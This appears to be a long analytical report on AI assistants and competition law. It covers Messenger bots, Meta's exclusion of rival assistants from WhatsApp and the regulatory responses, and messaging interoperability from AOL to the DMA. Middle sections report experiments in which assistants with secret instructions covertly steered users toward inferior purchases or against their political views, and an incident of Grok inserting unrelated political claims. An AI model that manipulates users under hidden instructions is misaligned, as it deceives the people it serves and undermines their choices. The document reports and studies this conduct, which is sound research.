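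Facebook's own assistant, M, also struggled, although Facebook needed nobody's permission to run it on Messenger. M could book restaurants and flights, but human staff handled the requests it didn't understand. It never got beyond a test with about 2,000 people, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018). Facebook closed M in January 2018 and kept only a feature that made suggestions during conversations.

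Some of the trouble came from conversation itself. In *Conversational UIs*, Dan Grover, a product manager at WeChat, counted 73 taps, mostly typing, to order a pizza from a bot that Microsoft was using to advertise its tools. Pizza Hut's account inside WeChat used menus and a payment system that was already set up, so ordering there took 16 taps, including six for a PIN. WeChat had more than eight million business accounts. Grover argued that it succeeded because it spared people the work of installing apps, logging in and paying, not because it talked to them. WeChat's owner also controlled its platform, so control alone can't explain why Messenger's bots failed.

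Facebook also moved away from typed conversation. In 2016 it added ready-made replies that users could tap, and in March 2017 it introduced a permanent menu and let developers switch off typing. Syd Lawrence, who ran a company that made bots, told The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) that "no one wants to talk to a chatbot." He welcomed the change and said that one customer's bot did almost 10,000% better than the customer's mobile website at a common task. Others wondered why anyone would use a bot that was no different from a website.

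### What the failure means for the warnings

The capture argument assumes that an assistant inside a popular app will reach people at almost no cost. Messenger's bots suggest that such reach isn't enough, since Facebook could put them in front of 900 million people but couldn't get people to return to bots that didn't work.

The failure is much weaker evidence about Ezrachi and Stucke's warning, because people have to rely on an assistant before it can mislead them in the way they described. The bots of 2016 recognised certain phrases and usually answered from a script, and the language models of the time could not hold a general conversation. Poncho's chief executive said people had expected to be able to ask bots for anything. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now come much closer to meeting that expectation, so the warnings apply to a kind of product that barely existed when they were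 first made.

Facebook also had no successful assistant of its own to favour in 2016. By 2024 it had one, Meta AI, which appeared at the top of Messenger's chat list and in search bars across the company's apps (Fortune, 2024). Meta later used its rules for WhatsApp to shut out rival assistants.

Researchers have also begun to test whether an assistant with a hidden aim can change what people choose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Each person rated four options for a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, then consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers increased people's preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to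 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. At least roughly four in five people still called them helpful.

The choices were hypothetical and the researchers picked the options, so a shopper who reads reviews or compares prices might be harder to mislead. But the experiment supports the part of the warning about purchases. Someone who asks an assistant which tracker to buy gives it a chance to recommend a particular one.

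### An experiment on covert political persuasion

Politics is different because people seldom ask an assistant about it. Many studies have found that chatbots can change political opinions, but in nearly all of them researchers arranged the conversation in advance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. These results don't show how much an assistant could change opinions during ordinary use.

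Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built their own assistant, based on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks so that they could get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

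- 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant throughout.
- 632 people had the ordinary assistant, followed by one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

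The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
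| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

On the question about $1,500 a month, the covert effect was too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero, mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

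Even people who received the arguments shifted their opinions by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Those whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may be weak arguments, as the covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Both models were able to persuade people more strongly in a separate test, where a single open conversation with either one shifted opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

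An earlier trial in the same project gave a result between these extremes. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly presented it more favourably to some of them. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work better when people are already discussing the subject. But only 0.7% of conversations on the platform during the eight weeks concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the participants were more politically engaged than most voters.

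### What a longer or wider test might find

These results are good evidence against the idea that a company could change many people's minds by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. They are much less informative about the effect of one assistant that a whole population uses for years. Participants still had other sources of news, and so did their friends. If nearly everyone used the same assistant, its slant could also reach people through journalists, teachers and relatives who had used it. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks is a short time. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, and they don't know whether that effect lasted.

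The assistant in the experiment added arguments, but Ezrachi and Stucke also worried about what an assistant might leave out. When someone asked for the news, it could choose slanted sources or omit an inconvenient story without adding any remark that the user could notice. Velez and colleagues say that biased sources could have a larger effect than their instructions did. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only giving it instructions. But they expect smaller effects on subjects where people already hold strong views. Outside researchers could also detect a slant by regularly asking an assistant the same questions.

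A small effect could still matter in a close election if an assistant had enough users. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to push harder and risk being caught. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people quickly noticed. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the strong effects measured in studies have carried over to the real world. This is reassuring about open campaigns, but successful covert ones would be harder to find.

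Even the restrained arguments about basic income made people in the covert group slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the paid study. The researchers think the risk of losing users would discourage companies from trying this. That risk would deter them only if leaving is easy, and people may put up with an assistant they distrust if it is built into the app their friends use.

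## WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI assistants

By mid-2025, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and several smaller assistants on WhatsApp. These assistants were far more capable than the Messenger bots of 2016, and this time Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had a competing assistant, Meta AI, built into the app. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban the outside assistants. Competition authorities in Italy, the European Union, Brazil and Türkiye intervened, and Meta now allows rival assistants only in those places.

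### How assistants used the WhatsApp Business API

The outside assistants reached people through the WhatsApp Business API, which Meta built for companies to exchange messages with their customers. An airline might use it to send a boarding pass, or a shop to confirm an order. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to Schrepel's analysis of the full text of the European Commission's decision on the dispute.

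To offer an AI assistant on WhatsApp, a company sets up a business account with its own phone number. Messages travel between WhatsApp and the company's computers much as they did with Messenger's bots, but a language model writes the assistant's replies. Çelebi (2025), in *Meta bans AI chatbots using WhatsApp Business API*, describes how OpenAI and Perplexity launched numbers that people could add as contacts, which let both companies reach WhatsApp's three billion users without asking them to install anything.

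Meta calls these replies service messages. A company can send them only within 24 hours of a message from the user, so an assistant can answer questions but can't start a conversation. Messages that a business sends first, such as advertisements, have their own rules and prices.

Luzia, an assistant from a Spanish start-up, launched on WhatsApp in April 2023. Microsoft's Copilot followed in the autumn of 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. Poke, from a small Californian company, was also available on WhatsApp. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for service messages, so these companies could answer unlimited questions without paying.

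Some AI assistants depended on WhatsApp more than others. People who lost access to ChatGPT there could use its app or website, and probably knew that both existed. Fewer people would have looked for Luzia or Poke outside WhatsApp.

The competition law blogger escadas notes in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* that users could start chatting with Meta AI from various points within WhatsApp, whether or not they had asked for it. They didn't have to find a phone number first.

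### The terms of 15 October 2025

Meta's new terms restricted "AI Providers". The clause, which Dataconomy reproduces, covered companies that provide or develop language models, general-purpose assistants or "similar technologies as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". These companies could no longer use the API to offer such technology when it was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" of their service, and Meta also had sole discretion to decide when it was.

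This test is easy to apply to a bank whose bot uses a language model to answer questions about lost cards, where the AI is incidental, and to ChatGPT, where the AI is the product. The wording doesn't settle other cases. A language school could run a tutor that teaches Spanish by chatting about anything the student likes, or a travel company could run an assistant that plans holidays and also helps with homework when asked. Meta, which has a competing assistant, would decide whether to allow them.

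The exemption for customer service was broad. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025) reports that businesses could still use AI for support functions, including automated customer service. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* reports that they could also hire an AI company to supply the technology, with restrictions. OpenAI could therefore power a shop's bot on WhatsApp but couldn't offer ChatGPT there, even if both used the same model and sent the same number of messages.

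The ban applied immediately to AI companies that were new to WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 to those already on it. OpenAI confirmed that its WhatsApp contact would stop working. Microsoft announced that Copilot would leave on 15 January, as MediaPost's *WhatsApp Gives Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity The Boot* reported. By that date, Meta had exempted users with Italian and Brazilian phone numbers because authorities in both countries were already taking action against the company.

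### The European case from investigation to appeal

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Meta on 4 December 2025, under competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. The investigation covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except for Italy, whose competition authority already had a case against Meta.

The Commission sent Meta a statement of objections on 9 February 2026 (date from TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*). A statement of objections sets out the case against a company, which can then inspect the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. This one concerned only a temporary order. The Commission thought the ban would make it harder for new assistants to enter the market and could marginalise smaller ones, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*.

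On 4 March, before any order came, Meta replaced the European ban with a fee of between €0.0490 and €0.1323 for each message an assistant sent, depending on the user's country. The arrangement took effect on 11 March, and Digital Watch's *EU competition scrutiny pushes Meta to reopen WhatsApp AI access* (2026) reports that Meta offered it for 12 months.

In a supplementary statement of objections on 15 April, the Commission told Meta that a fee this high seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had, as Mobile World Live's *EU warns Meta on WhatsApp AI fee policy* (2026) reported the next day. Meta then made a second offer, to give assistants free access for one month from 13 May while it discussed possible commitments with the Commission. Commitments are promises that the Commission can make binding instead of ruling that a company broke the law.

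That offer explains why Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) dates the end of charges in the EU to 13 May, almost four weeks before the Commission ordered free access on 9 June. Meta had stopped charging voluntarily and intended the pause to last a month. The order came a few days before the pause was due to end, and Meta did not resume charging.

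The European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. With annual revenue of $200 billion, roughly Meta's level, the daily penalty could reach about $27 million.

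Meta appealed to the General Court of the European Union in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. No court ruling had appeared by early December 2026. An appeal doesn't suspend an order like this unless the court agrees, and in October Meta's pricing page still listed access in the EU as free.

### The legal test for a temporary order

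The Commission had to show an infringement of competition law "at first sight", which takes less proof than a final decision, and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

To establish an infringement, the Commission first had to show that Meta was dominant in a market. It found that Meta had dominated the market for consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, mainly through WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that the Commission relied on WhatsApp's many users and on network effects. Many Europeans use more than one messaging app, but a company can be dominant even if its customers also use rivals.

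Whether Meta had abused that position was a harder question. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that a dominant company has to share something it built for its own use only under strict conditions. One condition is that the rival can't do without the thing it wants to use and has no actual or potential substitute. Meta would have had a good defence under that test, at least against OpenAI, since ChatGPT became popular without WhatsApp.

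In February 2025 the same court made an exception to *Bronner* in *Android Auto*, a case about Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, a rival doesn't have to prove that the platform is indispensable. It also treated a company's earlier decision to let others in as evidence that it built the platform for them.

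The Commission applied this reasoning to WhatsApp. Meta had developed the API for outside businesses and had kept it open to them from at least May 2022 until the ban. The Commission therefore asked only whether the ban departed from normal competition and could exclude rivals, and it concluded that both were true. It treated the March 2026 fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access".

The Commission's WhatsApp decision was new in using rivals' earlier access to decide that the stricter law on refusals to supply didn't apply at all. It is the only one of the 676 Commission decisions Schrepel analysed that cites *Android Auto*. In earlier cases where a dominant company cut off an existing customer, the Commission and the courts still used the stricter law and treated the earlier supply as one factor among several. In a case about watch repairs, the Commission held that earlier supply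 wasn't enough on its own.

Lawyers disagree about how much this reasoning helps the Commission's case. The blogger escadas argued in 2025 that *Android Auto* clearly covered the WhatsApp API and that Meta's new terms probably broke the law by themselves. Steptoe accepts that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it from the start, but expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp. If the General Court agrees with Steptoe, much of the Commission's case will be harder to prove, especially where the largest rivals are concerned.

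The Commission's approach could also make other companies less willing to open their services. Meta opened the API to all businesses in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it can hardly have meant to invite assistants like it. A company planning a similar interface today might admit only a few named kinds of business, or none. The Commission answered that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and so can't claim that access would discourage it from investing. That answer covers Meta's past investment but not other companies' future decisions.

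The Commission argued that the case was urgent because the market for assistants was at an early stage, when small companies could still challenge large ones, and rivals' loss of access to WhatsApp could strengthen Meta in ways that no later ruling would undo. According to Steptoe, the Commission established in its previous interim order, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, that it can act against this kind of gradual harm without waiting for an immediate threat.

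The evidence that the case was urgent is weaker than the evidence that Meta is dominant. In the American survey of June 2026 described earlier, only 0.6% of users made Meta AI their main assistant, so the market does not look about to tip towards Meta. But Americans use WhatsApp less than Europeans do, and the Commission only had to show a risk of harm to competition.

### Meta's arguments and the replies

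Meta argued that outside assistants put technical pressure on its systems. This is plausible, because an open-ended conversation with an assistant produces many more messages than an order confirmation. But the ban depended on what a company offered, not how many messages it sent. A start-up's assistant with a thousand users had to leave, while a large retailer's AI bot could stay. A limit on messages would have dealt with the load more directly. The Commission rejected the argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera also pointed out that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to resume what it had been doing until January.

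A related argument was that Meta had built the API for businesses serving their customers, not for companies distributing chatbots. That may well have been Meta's original plan, but its terms did not restrict AI assistants before October 2025, and Luzia had by then been using the API openly for two and a half years.

Meta also said that rivals did not need WhatsApp because they had other ways to reach people. The Commission replied that access does not legally have to be indispensable, and that WhatsApp is an important entry point without which smaller assistants in particular could lose their chance to grow. The second argument is stronger for Luzia than for ChatGPT, but the order gives both the same free access, and the Commission did not try to separate large companies from small ones. Ribera acknowledged that half of the companies that complained were American.

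After the order, Meta mainly complained that large AI companies would get for free what European businesses pay for, Chan reported. This was only partly right in June 2026. Other businesses paid for some kinds of message, but Meta was not charging them for replies to customers either. It resumed charging all businesses for service messages on 1 October 2026.

The complaint has been stronger since then. A shop in Lyon now pays when it answers a customer's question on WhatsApp, while an AI company pays nothing to answer the same person there. This is because the order keeps the terms for assistants as they were in October 2025.

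One possible compromise would let Meta charge AI assistants the same price per reply that other businesses pay. The Commission didn't say in its decision whether that would be lawful. Schrepel found no earlier abuse-of-dominance order in which the Commission set the price of access at zero, and notes that the Commission left open what fee Meta could eventually charge. Equal prices still wouldn't put rivals on an equal footing with Meta AI, because any fee Meta charged its own assistant would stay within the company.

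### What the fee would have cost

Meta's European fee ranged from about 5 to 13 cents a message. A user who gets ten replies a day would cost an assistant's maker between €14.70 and €39.69 over a 30-day month.

| Use by one person | Messages a month | Cost at the lowest rate | Cost at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply a day | 30 | €1.47 | €3.97 |
| Ten replies a day | 300 | €14.70 | €39.69 |
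| Ten replies a day, each split into three messages | 900 | €44.10 | €119.07 |

The last row matters because Meta charges for each message, not each answer. Its pricing page gives the example of an assistant that responds to one question with three messages within five minutes, which incurs three charges.

Leading assistants charge around €20 a month for a basic subscription. For a subscriber who gets ten single-message replies a day, Meta's fees would come to almost three quarters of the subscription price in the country with the lowest rate and about twice the price in the country with the highest. At the highest rate, five replies a day would use up the whole subscription. The company would also have to pay to run the model. Most people use assistants without paying, and a start-up with 100,000 such users, each getting ten replies a day, would owe Meta between €1.5 million and €4 million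 a month.

These figures support Ribera's claim that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", although Chan notes that Ribera gave no details at the time. Still, the fee was not a complete ban. A person who asks one question a week would cost an assistant's maker about 20 to 60 cents a month, which might be a reasonable price for finding new customers. A company could also write longer replies, or encourage regular users to move to its own app. But it could hardly afford to make WhatsApp the main place people used its assistant, which is what the small companies wanted.

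Meta had carried the same replies free for almost a year, so the cost of delivery alone is unlikely to explain a price of 5 to 13 cents. Meta could still argue that it needed some payment for carrying the traffic.

### Italy, Brazil and Türkiye

Italy's competition authority acted first, opening a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp without users having asked for it. The case did not initially cover the exclusion of rival assistants. The authority suspected Meta of tying, which means using a popular product to push a separate one on customers. It thought Meta was moving WhatsApp users into the new market for assistants instead of winning them over with a better product.

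After Meta announced the ban, the authority added it to the case on 25 November and began the procedure for interim measures. According to escadas, the proposed measures would suspend the new terms and stop Meta from giving Meta AI further prominence in WhatsApp at rivals' expense. The authority imposed interim measures in December 2025, before the ban applied to assistants already on WhatsApp.

The January deadline therefore did not cut off Italian users' access to those assistants. But the order evidently didn't prevent Meta from charging. On 16 February, Meta introduced a fee for messages to Italian numbers, more than three weeks before it did so elsewhere in Europe. Rivals had to pay for access in Italy until 13 May, when Meta suspended charges there as well.

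Brazil was the other country that Meta exempted from the ban in January 2026. PPC Land notes that Meta faced antitrust scrutiny there at the time. Meta accepts that Brazilian law requires it to admit rival assistants, but it began charging their makers for every message on 11 March and was still doing so in October. The makers pay nothing today when their assistants answer users in Portugal.

Türkiye's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta and imposed interim measures on 5 June 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta* reports the authority's preliminary finding that rival assistants might not be able to work on WhatsApp as easily or effectively as Meta AI. The authority told Meta not to leave rivals at a practical disadvantage. Haberler's *Rekabet Kurulundan, Meta'ya yapay zeka alanında soruşturma ve geçici tedbir kararı* (2026) reports that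 the investigation covers both how Meta integrated Meta AI into the app and how it blocked other companies. Meta's pricing page shows free access for assistants in Türkiye from 15 October, more than four months after the order.

| Place | Action by the authority | Meta's charge for assistants' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Investigation in July 2025, interim order in December 2025 | Charged from 16 February to 12 May 2026, free since then |
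| Rest of the European Economic Area | Investigation in December 2025, interim order in June 2026 | Charged from 11 March to 12 May 2026, free since then |
| Brazil | Antitrust scrutiny by January 2026 | Charged since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Investigation and interim order in June 2026 | Free since 15 October 2026 |
| All other countries | None that requires access | Meta does not admit rival assistants |

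Meta applies these rules according to the country code of the user's phone number. The United States, India and Britain are not on its list, so Meta's rivals can't offer general-purpose assistants to WhatsApp users there. The European order changed Meta's conduct in Europe but not its policy elsewhere, so a start-up still can't serve people worldwide through WhatsApp.

### Interim measures as a remedy

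The best reason for a temporary order is that the harm from waiting could have been harder to repair than the harm from a mistaken order. An ordinary competition investigation can take years, and a victory at the end is of little use to a start-up that has already closed. Even if the Commission had been proved right, it could not have brought back companies that failed while it waited. If the courts eventually decide that it was wrong about WhatsApp, Meta will have lost a measurable amount in fees.

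The European order was quick for a competition case, but it still came six months after the Commission opened its investigation and almost eight months after Meta changed its terms. In most of the European Economic Area, assistants already on WhatsApp were banned for eight weeks and then had to pay a fee for another nine. New assistants had no access from October to March. Italy acted sooner because its competition authority already had a case open against Meta and could extend it to cover the ban.

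The threat of an order also influenced Meta, which offered paid access less than a month after the first statement of objections and free access about four weeks after the second. Meta might have offered neither if the Commission could only have fined it several years later.

The Commission could design the remedy easily because it could restore an earlier arrangement. It didn't have to specify a new technical connection or calculate a fair price, and anyone can check whether Meta has gone back to its old terms. This approach works only where a platform's owner once let rivals in. If WhatsApp had always excluded AI assistants, the Commission would probably also have had to meet the strict *Bronner* test.

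Restoring the old terms also leaves Meta AI easier to reach than its rivals. Users can open Meta AI from several places in WhatsApp, but they have to know about a rival and find its number before they can message it. The European order covers access to the API, not the app's layout. The Italian and Turkish investigations cover Meta AI's integration into WhatsApp, so rulings against Meta there could go further than the European order.

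The Commission also imposed interim measures in 2001, on IMS Health, a company that sold data about medicine sales. The court suspended them within a few months, and the Commission later withdrew them. The court had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. Meta can make both objections to the WhatsApp order. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of a power that the Commission seldom uses.

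Ribera said there were about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe and hoped that many would use the access the order provides. But a company that builds its business on WhatsApp could lose free access if the General Court sides with Meta, if the Commission closes the case or accepts a fee, or when the order expires in June 2029. An investor might therefore reasonably prefer a start-up that spends its money on its own app.

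It is unclear how many rivals have returned. After the five-day deadline passed, Steptoe wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. Meta has since stated on its pricing page that assistants may operate in Europe without charge, but this doesn't show that any have returned or that their former users know. There appear to be no public figures for how many people now use rival assistants on WhatsApp, or for how many of those who lost one in January switched to Meta AI.

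## Orders to connect messaging services: AOL Instant Messenger and WhatsApp

The European order on WhatsApp let outside AI assistants into a messaging app. Regulators have also tried to make dominant messaging services exchange messages with their rivals, so that people can switch apps without losing touch with friends. In January 2001 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) attached a condition to AOL's merger with Time Warner, hoping that AOL would connect its messengers to others. When the FCC lifted the condition in 2003, AOL had still not connected them to any other service. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act has since March 2024 required Meta to connect WhatsApp to rivals that request it. Two small apps were the first to connect.

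### AOL against Microsoft

AOL Instant Messenger, or AIM, let people exchange short messages and see which of their friends were online. It was free and didn't require an AOL subscription. AOL also owned a similar service, ICQ. The two had about 80 million users in 1999, according to *The loyal client* (Lane and Zuckerman, 2026), a history of the programs people have used to reach online services.

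Microsoft launched MSN Messenger in July 1999. Its engineers had worked out AIM's private protocol, so MSN Messenger users could message people on AIM from the start. AOL changed the protocol to shut them out, and Microsoft quickly released a fix. AOL eventually used a bug in its own program to identify genuine copies of AIM. Its servers could trigger the bug, and only the genuine program would respond as expected. Yahoo and Prodigy also connected to AIM for a time, using code that AOL had published. While blocking these attempts, AOL said it expected instant messaging to become fully interoperable one day.

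AOL argued that it had to protect its members' privacy and security. The FCC was unconvinced because AOL gave no details, and because Microsoft and Yahoo, which also had reputations to protect, were willing to connect. The industry was discussing a common standard at the time, and a competitor testified that AOL had sent only eight of the thousands of emails in that discussion.

### The condition on the Time Warner merger

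The FCC did not regulate instant messaging, but AOL needed its approval to take over Time Warner's cable licences. In reviewing the merger, the FCC explained why a leading messenger might refuse to connect to rivals even though connecting would benefit its own users. Suppose 100 people use messengers, 60 of them on the largest service and 20 on each of two others. Without connections, someone on the largest service can reach 59 people and someone on a smaller one can reach 19. If all three connect, everyone can reach 99. Refusing to connect deprives each user of the large service of 40 possible contacts and each user of a small one of 80, so people tend to move to the large service.

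AOL replied that people could use several messengers at once, as millions did. The FCC answered that these people would need several programs, passwords and contact lists, and still couldn't hold a three-way conversation unless everyone used the same service. AOL also suggested that groups of friends could switch together. The FCC thought this was usually impossible, because each friend has a different set of friends.

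The condition was much narrower than this reasoning. It did not require AOL to open AIM or ICQ, and it exempted ordinary text messages and upgrades to AOL's existing products. It only stopped the merged company from offering new streaming video services, such as video calls, through its messengers over its own broadband network. AOL could launch them if it did one of three things:

- adopt a standard from a recognised body that connected its servers to those of other messaging companies
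- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor before the launch and with two more within 180 days
- show by "clear and convincing evidence" that circumstances had changed and the condition no longer served the public.

The condition would expire after five years in any case. The FCC chose video partly because AOL did not offer it yet, so a breach would be easy to spot. It also thought Time Warner's cable network and films would give AOL its greatest advantage in video.

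Microsoft and the internet company Excite@Home had pressed the FCC to go further and open AOL's existing text service, according to Next TV's *AOL-TIME WARNER DEAL CLOSES*. Michael Powell, an FCC commissioner, thought even the narrow condition went too far. Datamation quotes his complaint that AOL had to offer interoperability "for a product that does not as yet exist".

AOL could therefore keep its text service closed for as long as it was willing to do without video.

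### Why the FCC lifted the condition

In April 2003, AOL asked the FCC, which Powell now chaired, to remove the condition. AOL relied on the third option and submitted figures on its share of instant messaging users.

| Date | AOL's share | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% | Yahoo and Microsoft were about to launch competing messengers |
| March 2000 | 75.3% | The FCC was reviewing the merger |
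| December 2000 | 61.5% | The FCC was about to impose the condition |
| February 2003 | 58.5% | AOL was about to ask for its removal |

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) granted AOL's request by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that if the market were tipping towards AOL, AOL's share or at least its number of users would rise as the market grew. But according to the order, AOL lost 2% of its users between October 2002 and February 2003, while Microsoft gained 10% and Yahoo 4%.

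But most of the decline in AOL's share came before the condition existed. Its share fell by 38.5 percentage points in the 18 months before the merger, and by only three in the next 26 months. The condition can't explain the earlier fall, and the later one was weak evidence that circumstances had changed. The two dissenting commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, noted that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined.

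The telephone company BellSouth argued that the figures also overstated the strength of AOL's competitors. It cited a survey in which 20% of AOL's messaging users had a second service. If they had joined it only because AOL refused to connect to other services, the refusal was making AOL's competitors look stronger. The FCC answered that people who use several services aren't locked in to any of them. In 2001, though, it had treated this as a sign of how badly people wanted to reach friends on other services. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the figures weren't enough to tell which was right.

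Powell's better argument for removing the condition was that it discouraged AOL's competitors from connecting. Microsoft and Yahoo already offered video chat, and an agreement with AOL would have helped a third large company enter that market. Neither Microsoft nor Yahoo asked the FCC to keep the condition. For two and a half years, the condition's main effect seems to have been to keep AOL from offering video chat on its own network.

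Microsoft and Yahoo connected their messengers to each other in 2006. AOL shut down AIM in 2017, after most of its users had moved to text messages, social networks and phone apps. The fear that AOL would dominate video messaging had proved wrong, but many of the services that replaced AIM also did not let users message people on rival services.

### Programs that joined several networks

Some people used several messaging services together without waiting for AOL to connect AIM to the others. The program Trillian signed in to a person's accounts on AIM, MSN Messenger and Yahoo and showed all their friends in one place. The FCC called this "as if" interoperability. The person still needed an account on every network, so someone who had only AIM couldn't write to someone who had only Yahoo.

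The developers of Jabber, launched in 1999, went further and published its protocol, now called XMPP, so that anyone could run a server or write a program for it. A user on one XMPP server could write to a user on another, as with email. Some servers also ran gateways, which translated messages to and from closed networks such as AIM. This let people use one program for all their conversations, and it did not have to come from any of the networks' owners.

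Lane and Zuckerman call a program like this a "loyal client" because it serves the user's interests when they conflict with the service's. They also give web browsers that block advertisements as an example. In their account, AOL's competitors and eventually the whole industry came to tolerate XMPP gateways or connect in other ways, because people wanted to reach their friends without thinking about networks. They conclude that systems designed to interoperate won the competition among messaging services at the time.

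This is hard to reconcile with the fact that, as Lane and Zuckerman themselves note, most online chat now takes place on services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, which lack XMPP's openness. Gateways also depended on each network's owner, who could break them by changing the network's protocol, as AOL had done to Microsoft.

### How Google and Facebook dropped XMPP

Google gave XMPP its best chance of becoming as universal as email. Its messenger, Google Talk, used the protocol from its launch in 2005, and in 2006 Google let it exchange messages with other companies' XMPP servers, an arrangement called federation. In 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not federate, and in 2017 it ended the remaining connections to outside servers.

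Facebook never federated its chat service with others. From 2010 people could sign in to Facebook Chat with an outside XMPP program, but they could message only other Facebook users. Facebook ended this access in 2015.

Google said that few large services had connected to Talk and that much of the traffic from outside servers was spam. It also wanted to add features, such as group video calls, without having to fit them to a shared protocol. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft had connected its email service to Google Talk without letting Google connect in return. Both companies also had a commercial interest in people using their own apps, where they could show advertisements and change the design whenever they liked.

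Nothing obliged either company to continue. A company could also use an open standard without ever connecting to other services. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP but never opened it to other servers.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

Article 7 of the DMA requires messaging services that the European Commission has designated to connect with other messaging services. Meta can't avoid this duty by holding back a new product, as AOL could, because the duty covers basic functions that Meta already offers its own users. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out the stages in which the duty takes effect.

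| Function | WhatsApp | Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| The same in group chats | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | September 2027 |

WhatsApp and Messenger are the only two services with this duty. The Commission also investigated Apple's iMessage, but decided in February 2024 not to designate it. Article 7 therefore does not require Apple to connect iMessage to other messengers, although Apple is a gatekeeper for other services.

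A company that wants to connect starts with Meta's reference offer, a public document containing the terms. It applies to Meta, signs a confidentiality agreement to get the detailed specifications, then builds the connection and tests it with Meta. The company can ask for all the functions or only some. Meta must make the requested functions work within three months of a reasonable request and can't charge for the connection.

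The law also requires Meta to preserve end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the companies that carry it can't read it. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, a published method that the makers of the Signal app developed. According to BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, an outside company can use Signal's own software, get a sublicence through Meta, or use a different method that is equally secure and works with WhatsApp.

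The outside app can connect directly to WhatsApp's servers, or its maker can put its own server in between. The second arrangement gives the maker more control and lets it see who is writing to whom and when, though it can't read the messages.

### The first connections to WhatsApp

The first two apps connected in November 2025, 20 months after the duty began. They were BirdyChat, a Latvian messenger for work, and Haiket, which specialises in voice messages. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) says the solution took more than three years of work with European messaging services and the Commission.

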